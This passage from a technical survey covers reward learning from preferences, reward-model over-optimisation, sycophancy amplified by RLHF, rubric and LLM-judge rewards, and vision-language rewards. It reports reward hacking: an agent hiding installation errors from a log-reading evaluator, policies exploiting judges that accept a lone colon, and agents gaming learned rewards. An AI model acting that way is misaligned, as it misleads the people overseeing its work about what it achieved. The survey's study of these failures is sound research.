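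With about 180 answers or more, the rewards learned from these answers produced nearly optimal policies under both formulas. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers solely to help the summed-reward formula, which did worse than a random policy without it, so the comparison was not biased against that formula. However, the workers knew the exact reward and could see the whole map, which makes good decisions easier to recognise than in most real tasks.

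Regret is also hard to compute because it depends on $v^*$, which depends on the reward being learned. An exact method would have to solve the planning problem again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximated $v^*$ from a set of policies prepared in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler.

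*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but researchers fit a model that assumes they judge by summed reward. The network then learns $Q^*-v^*$, the advantage of each action. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $v^*$ as the potential. The optimal policies therefore stay the same as long as the environment does, apart from any effect of the unknown constant per step.

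### Evaluators who see only the log

Both formulas assume that the person knows what happened in the clip. This assumption failed when the gripper hid its object from the camera, and Lang and colleagues give an example with software. An agent installs a program by typing commands, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log shows neither an error nor a success, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the program or hid a failed installation.

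Suppose a working installation is worth 1, an untouched computer 0 and a failed installation −2, and that attempts succeed half the time. Suppose also that when the evaluator sees a silent log, she believes there is a 70% chance that the computer is untouched and a 30% chance that the installation failed. A silent log is then worth −0.6 to her on average.

| Policy | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
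|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |
| Attempt it and show errors | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attempt it and hide errors | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Doing nothing is best, but a reward model trained on her choices gives the highest return to hiding errors. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure, so hiding them would no longer give the agent an advantage. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true values are equal for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's exact policy, but they call this case unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so the evaluator would have to keep updating her beliefs to match it.

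In small proof-of-concept experiments, their correction for the evaluator's beliefs improved performance.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even from the correct answers of a teacher who sees everything. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce good and bad runs, and a program compared the runs by true reward. They trained the reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, tested it on comparisons between 60 new runs, then froze it and trained a policy on it.

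| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward itself ranked the bad policies above the good ones, so poor policy training cannot explain the gap. In the reaching task, the average return under the learned reward was 45.0 for the policy that mostly failed and 3.4 for the one that mostly succeeded.

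In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where the distance and the signed difference in position decrease together. The reward model learned the signed difference, which is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. The robot could lower this value by moving the spoon past the mouth, so it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the data. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds not found in any recorded run.

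The test accuracy did not reveal these errors because the test runs came from the same source as the training runs. Policy training then moved the robot to states where the learned reward differs from the true reward. Removing the joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs helped a great deal with reaching but not with feeding, where the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on.

Noisy answers made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy. In one comparison, a reward model that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation answers produced a worse policy than one that had trained on less data and predicted 98.5%. Missing inputs had a similar effect. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy missing the same inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the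 true reward, so only the reward model needed that information.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the states in the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and did even worse. They ran only a preliminary test of collecting new comparisons during training. This could work for the feeding robot, at least, because anyone who compared a spoon at the patient's mouth with one behind the head would contradict the learned rule.

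## Reward models for language models and their over-optimisation, from 2019

Learning from comparisons needed few changes to work on text. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra output that gives a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a whole answer $y$. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used in 2017, with these scores in place of the summed rewards of two clips. The policy is also a language model, and it receives the score only when it finishes an answer.

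The policy starts from a model $\pi_0$ that already writes fluently, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that model. The full reward for an answer is

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that training has made 100 times as probable gets a penalty of $0.1\times\log 100=0.46$.

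*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this method to four tasks, including writing in a positive tone and summarising articles. During the project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pushed the model towards natural language, so the model produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labelers' standards.

### Summaries and instructions

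Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on this feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, which had only imitated human summaries, 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers their preference rate by about five points.

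The team then trained policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with a misspelt, profane plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow almost the same template. The comparisons used to train the reward model presumably included nothing like this text, so the model had not learned to give it a low score.

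Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, then fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of the model's answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the model to score higher on the reward model. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

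### The best policy under a KL penalty

What should the policy converge to if training works perfectly? For a single prompt, the problem is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

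$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta+\eta=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the starting policy $\pi_0$ with each answer's probability re-weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. An answer that $\pi_0$ would never give still has zero probability. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior, which explains the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

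Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward, giving $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. It then substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. The language model can then learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

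### Gao's curves

Stiennon and colleagues had shown that performance eventually falls, but measuring the fall precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model from the InstructGPT project labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and its score served as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

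They optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-$n$ changes the distribution of answers without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n=1{,}000$.

Two simple curves fit the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ when the starting policy's average score is set to zero. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and each curve peaks where its derivative is zero.

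| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(a-b\,d)$ | $d(a-b\log d)$ |
| Peaks at | $d=a/2b$ | $d=e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Back to the starting score at | $d=a/b$ | $d=e^{a/b}$ |

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Sampling more than that makes the chosen answer worse on average, although its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d=0$, because its slope is infinite there.

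With larger proxy reward models, the score peaked at a higher value and at a larger KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was almost the same for every proxy size, and $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For example, if $a=1$ and $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, and the score there rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than Pan and colleagues' experiments might suggest, where larger agents exploited flawed rewards more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because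 it started better, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the model may also give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy aren't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer whose proxy score is 2 above the mean has, on average, a true score 1 above the mean, so the noise halves the gain but doesn't make the true score fall.

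KL divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so a divergence of 10 means much more optimisation for best-of-$n$ than for reinforcement learning. Also, the gold score measures agreement with another neural network. If human labelers make systematic mistakes, the proxy learns them, and this experiment can't detect the damage.

### What later experiments added

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of that divergence, $d$, which they had used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well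 as their reinforcement-learning curve. The evidence that true reward rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in their formula.

The missing law for data came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the problem as picking a good answer from a pool whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved two limits on the average gain. A policy with KL divergence $K$ from a starting policy that ignores the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains why Gao's scores rise roughly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ at first. And since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, the policy can do no better than the best of those. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. Together, apart from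 constants,

$$\text{gain}\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}}.$$

Adding data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also suggests optimising only up to a KL divergence of about $\log M$. It predicts no gain beyond that point, but it doesn't describe the fall in true reward from over-optimisation.

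To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiments therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but are weaker evidence for the square root. The researchers selected or re-weighted existing answers and did not train any policies.

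### Why a small error can still be costly

High test accuracy did not stop the feeding robot from moving its spoon behind the patient's head, and the reason is general.

Let scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on answers from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ gives some worthless answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the reward model can score that answer 1 and all others correctly, and its average error is still only $\varepsilon$. A policy that only maximises the score may then give the worthless answer every time. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A small enough error guarantees a good policy, but how small it must be depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviour. For any fixed error, some data distributions permit a bad policy, and regularising the policy does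 not remove the problem.

A KL penalty does buy something, and the formula for the best policy shows how much. With scores between 0 and 1, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was. The average error under the new policy is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big|r_\theta(y)-r(y)\big|\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}\,\varepsilon,$$

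where $r$ is now the true reward. At $\beta=1$ the error can grow by a factor of 2.7, at $\beta=0.2$ by 148, and at $\beta=0.1$ by 22,000. Suppose the worthless answer has a starting probability of 0.1% and all others score 0. Its probability after training is 13% at $\beta=0.2$ and 96% at $\beta=0.1$. A strong penalty therefore makes the test error informative, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

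Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scores have no upper limit, even a tiny KL divergence can be too much. Their result applies when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, answers with an error above 1,000 start with a probability of one in a million. If the policy gives them 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. With errors above a million, it can gain as much at a divergence of 0.00015. The probabilities of other answers barely change, so the policy's average score can rise enormously while the policy is no more useful than before.

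If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that arbitrarily good answers exist. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting model, yet gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring about failures caused by heavy-tailed errors, but real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. For example, a reward model may consistently overrate long answers, which the policy can easily produce.

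### Ensembles, fresh labels and penalties

Christiano and colleagues already averaged three reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that averaging isn't cautious, because a single member that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. It tests two alternatives: taking the lowest score in the ensemble, and subtracting a multiple of the variance,

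$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y)\big).$$

Suppose five models score a strange answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score an ordinary answer 1.5. The strange answer has the higher average (2 versus 1.5), but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum (1.5 versus 1) and also scores higher under the formula above with $\lambda=0.5$ (1.5 versus 0).

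Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Five models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, and then their variance is low even though the reward is wrong. Ensembles also need extra memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that works with a single reward model.

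Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly, as it did in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games. For language models, Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds of optimisation, with a new reward model before each. If every round covers an equal share of the distance $d$ and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. With $a=1$, $b=0.4$ and $d=4.5$, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 4.3. They did not test this extrapolation, and it can't hold for very large $k$.

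Experiments differ on whether KL penalties help. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given KL divergence, so it offered no benefit over stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without. The two results are consistent if the policy without a penalty was trained past its peak.

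The same 2025 experiments included a reward model trained to score unfamiliar answers pessimistically. With this reward model, the policy did better without the KL penalty, and it performed well despite moving far from the starting model. A large KL divergence is therefore a warning sign only if the reward model scores unfamiliar text too highly.

### Sycophancy

Language models often agree with a user's false belief, and preference training can make this worse. Unlike the garbled summaries, this problem can arise even when the reward model is fitted without error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume unlimited preference comparisons and perfect optimisation, and trace the problem to the comparisons themselves.

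Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. When people compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, 60% prefer the agreeing one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer's score is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ higher. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{4.05}=58$, so a 60% preference among labelers raises the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 94%.

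Real answers within each group have different scores. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers under $\pi_0$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0).$$

When the penalty is strong, whether training raises or lowers the share of agreeing answers depends on which group has the higher average score. When it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose correcting answers all score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5%, perhaps the most charming, score 4. Correcting answers then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.2. If both groups start at 50%, the share of agreeing answers falls to 44% at $\beta=2$ but rises to 95% at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.5$, a check of average scores or a short trial run would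 have wrongly suggested that training reduces sycophancy.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the team added incorrect hints to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As predicted, increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use the same formula to predict which mistakes a robot opening drawers will make more often after training.

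An ensemble would not help much here, since all its members learn the same preference from the same people. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure that preference more precisely. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest to the ordinary result of training. They did not test it in practice. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had found that a cruder penalty on agreement reduces sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling. Any such penalty needs a program that detects agreement, and a policy trained against that program may learn to agree in ways it misses.

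### Written criteria as a reward

Another way to reduce labelers' biases is to write down what makes an answer good and have a language model apply it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this for harmful requests. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of written principles, and then learned to imitate the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices replaced human judgments of harmfulness in the reward model's training data, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. The resulting assistant tended to explain its objections instead of just refusing.

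The principles make the intended standard public and easy to change, but the judging model still has to interpret them. If earlier training on human feedback led that model to favour agreeable answers, its choices can pass on that bias.

A rubric is more specific: it lists criteria for one particular prompt. A language model checks each one, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets,

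$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be to recommend emergency care (weight 5), ask about current medicines (3) and avoid jargon (2). An answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on such scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they report relative gains of up to about 30% over training on a single overall rating from a language model.

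Rubrics have the same weakness as other hand-written rewards, because they don't penalise faults that no criterion covers. The chest-pain answer could recommend emergency care, then add a dangerous home remedy, and still earn 0.7. The judge can also fail. Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models checking answers against a reference solution sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no solution after it. One policy had learned to exploit this during training and had begun to produce little else.

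For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, although models have gamed coding tests as well. Reward models remain useful where no such check exists, and in 2026 researchers were also trying them where one does. An ordinary reward model can't change its standards after training. The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) infers what counts as better from a few example comparisons supplied with each new pair. With more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. When it provided the reward for training on mathematics problems, accuracy was more than 2.5 points higher than when a program that checked the answers did.

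They also added a penalty that keeps the reward model from becoming certain. With 16 examples and a penalty weight of 1, the preference probability that minimises the loss on a training pair is $17/18$, or 94%, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing it towards 100%. The penalty limits the gap between the scores of two answers, which gives a policy less to exploit. But if the examples favour the wrong answer, the reward model will still rank it first.

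## Scoring behaviour against a written instruction, 2018–2024

A chatbot's reward model scores a text answer against a text prompt. A robot or game-playing agent also receives its instruction as text, but its behaviour is a sequence of images and actions. To score that behaviour, a network has to learn what carrying out an instruction looks like.

### Judges trained for one environment

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent to move coloured blocks in a grid world, given instructions such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The method, AGILE, adapts the adversarial training of GAIL. A network $D(c,s)$ learns to estimate the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. Its positive examples are instructions paired with pictures of the finished arrangement, so nobody has to demonstrate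 how to move the blocks. Its negative examples are states that the agent reached while trying to follow an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 when $D(c,s)>0.5$ and 0 otherwise.

As the agent improves, more of its states are correct arrangements, which the network would otherwise learn to reject. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by $D$ and left the highest-scoring ones out of training. Their best setting excluded the top 75%.

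With 990 possible instructions, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. It did equally well on instructions held back from training. The team then tried 36 instructions for which they had not written a reward, such as arranging blocks in a circle, and supplied 100,000 example arrangements. The agent built the right shape in 92% of trials with four blocks, but in only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

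Early in training, the network had a false-positive rate between 20% and 50% but missed very few successes. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these false positives helped, because the agent got some reward before it could complete a task. The network kept learning from the agent's latest states, and its accuracy eventually reached 99.5%.

A frozen judge can't correct itself in this way, so false positives can do more damage than missed successes. Suppose a policy completes the task 80% of the time. If the judge misses half of the successes at random, the policy's average reward per attempt falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is still more than a policy that always fails would get. But if the judge recognises every success and also accepts some easily reached wrong state 90% of the time, a policy that heads for that state averages 0.9, so training will favour that policy.

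Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the game's own reward and used language only to add a bonus. They chose Montezuma's Revenge, where a standard agent scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Online workers wrote 6,870 descriptions of three-second clips of human play. They trained a network called LEARN to predict whether a description matches the actions in a clip.

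LEARN's input is a list $f_t$ of how often the agent has taken each action so far. If $p(f_t)$ is the predicted probability of a match, the potential and the bonus are

$$\phi(f_t)=p(f_t)-\big(1-p(f_t)\big),\qquad r^{\text{lang}}_t=\gamma\,\phi(f_t)-\phi(f_{t-1}).$$

When an action raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the potential rises from 0 to 0.6, and the bonus is 0.59 at $\gamma=0.99$. Because this is potential-based shaping, a misleading sentence can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policies are optimal.

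Across 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 without it. They learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and more slowly in one. LEARN interpreted the word "jump" poorly, probably because players usually jump while moving left or right, and people describe jumping in place, jumping left and jumping right the same way.

Both methods were tied to the environment they were trained in. AGILE needed more than 100,000 labelled examples from one grid world for its best results. LEARN did not take the screen as input, so it could not determine which direction "go towards the ladder" required. Its action counts also have no meaning in a game with different controls. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) improved on LEARN's results, but again on 15 tasks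 from Montezuma's Revenge.

### A shared space for pictures and sentences

The internet contains a huge number of pictures with captions, and a network trained on them already connects many words with what they look like. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output a vector, called an embedding, in the same space. For a batch of $N$ captioned images, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

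$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones, plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions.

A researcher can use CLIP as a reward function by embedding the instruction once and the camera image at every step. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This method needs no labels for a new task. However, CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so its loss doesn't make the similarity to "an open drawer" rise steadily as a drawer slides out.

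### MineCLIP

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes its task descriptions from the video game Minecraft, where players have no fixed goal. The team collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of the game and adapted CLIP to Minecraft using 640,000 short clips from them, each paired with the words spoken at the time. The resulting model, MineCLIP, compares a sentence with the last 16 frames the agent has seen.

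For each task, MineCLIP also receives some wrong descriptions, such as "hunt a cow" when the task is to shear a sheep. If it assigns probability $P$ to the right one out of $N$, the reward is

$$r=\max\big(P-1/N,\;0\big).$$

With four descriptions, a probability of 0.7 earns 0.45, and anything at or below the 0.25 expected from guessing earns nothing.

The table gives success rates on the eight tasks that a program could check. In these tasks, the agents trained with MineCLIP also received a reward for actual success.

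| Task | MineCLIP and success | Hand-written dense reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

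The averages are 37%, 45% and 7%. Fan and colleagues call the first two comparable because the difference is not statistically significant. But with only eight tasks, and results that varied by up to 40 percentage points between training runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The gain over the success reward alone, from 7% to 37%, is much clearer. CLIP without the Minecraft videos scored 0% on all eight tasks, probably because the game's blocky animals look unlike real ones.

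Four other tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean, had no success check, so MineCLIP provided both the reward and the final success labels. These labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 runs per task, though an agent could still learn behaviour that those runs did not include.

Fan and colleagues ran into one such loophole. When the task was to find a stationary object, the agent could learn to stare at it from a distance, because every frame with the object in view earned a reward. They switched to rewarding the change in probability, $P_t-P_{t-1}$. These rewards add up to the final probability minus the first, so continuing to stare adds nothing. The change worked badly for moving animals, with a success rate of only 7.6% for milking a cow. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) reused MineCLIP with a different safeguard, rewarding the agent only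 when the score reached a new high for the episode.

### Poses from a single sentence

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, without further training, as a reward model to train a simulated humanoid to take up poses for which nobody had written a reward. They described each task only with a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used the first wording they tried.

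The humanoid learned five of the eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues think CLIP can't detect such small differences. A trial counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the robot held the pose for at least half of the time.

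Training success depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of trials. More realistic colours raised the success rate to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car up a mountain, training failed until the researchers added realistic textures.

They also had to prevent the agent from learning the task from episode length alone. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart. An episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up, as happened with the untrained discriminator on the Hopper. They therefore stopped episodes from ending when the pole fell.

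A similarity score also depends on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the task. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf s$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, all of length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The reward becomes

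$$R_\alpha(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\|^2.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this equals the cosine similarity. At $\alpha=1$ it depends only on how far the image has moved along the line from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, and the third reflects the lighting. Let $\mathbf b=(1,0,0)$ and $\mathbf g=(0.8,0.6,0)$. A standing robot in normal light has the embedding $(1,0,0)$, and a kneeling robot in odd light has $(0.6,0.48,0.64)$. The standing robot has the higher cosine similarity with $\mathbf g$, 0.80 to 0.77. At $\alpha=1$ the lighting no longer affects the score, and the kneeling robot scores higher, 0.999 to 0.80.

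The baseline prompt helped less than this example suggests. It made the reward smoother in the mountain task, and for kneeling it brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller versions of CLIP. Five poses succeeded without it, and adding it did not make the three failed poses succeed.

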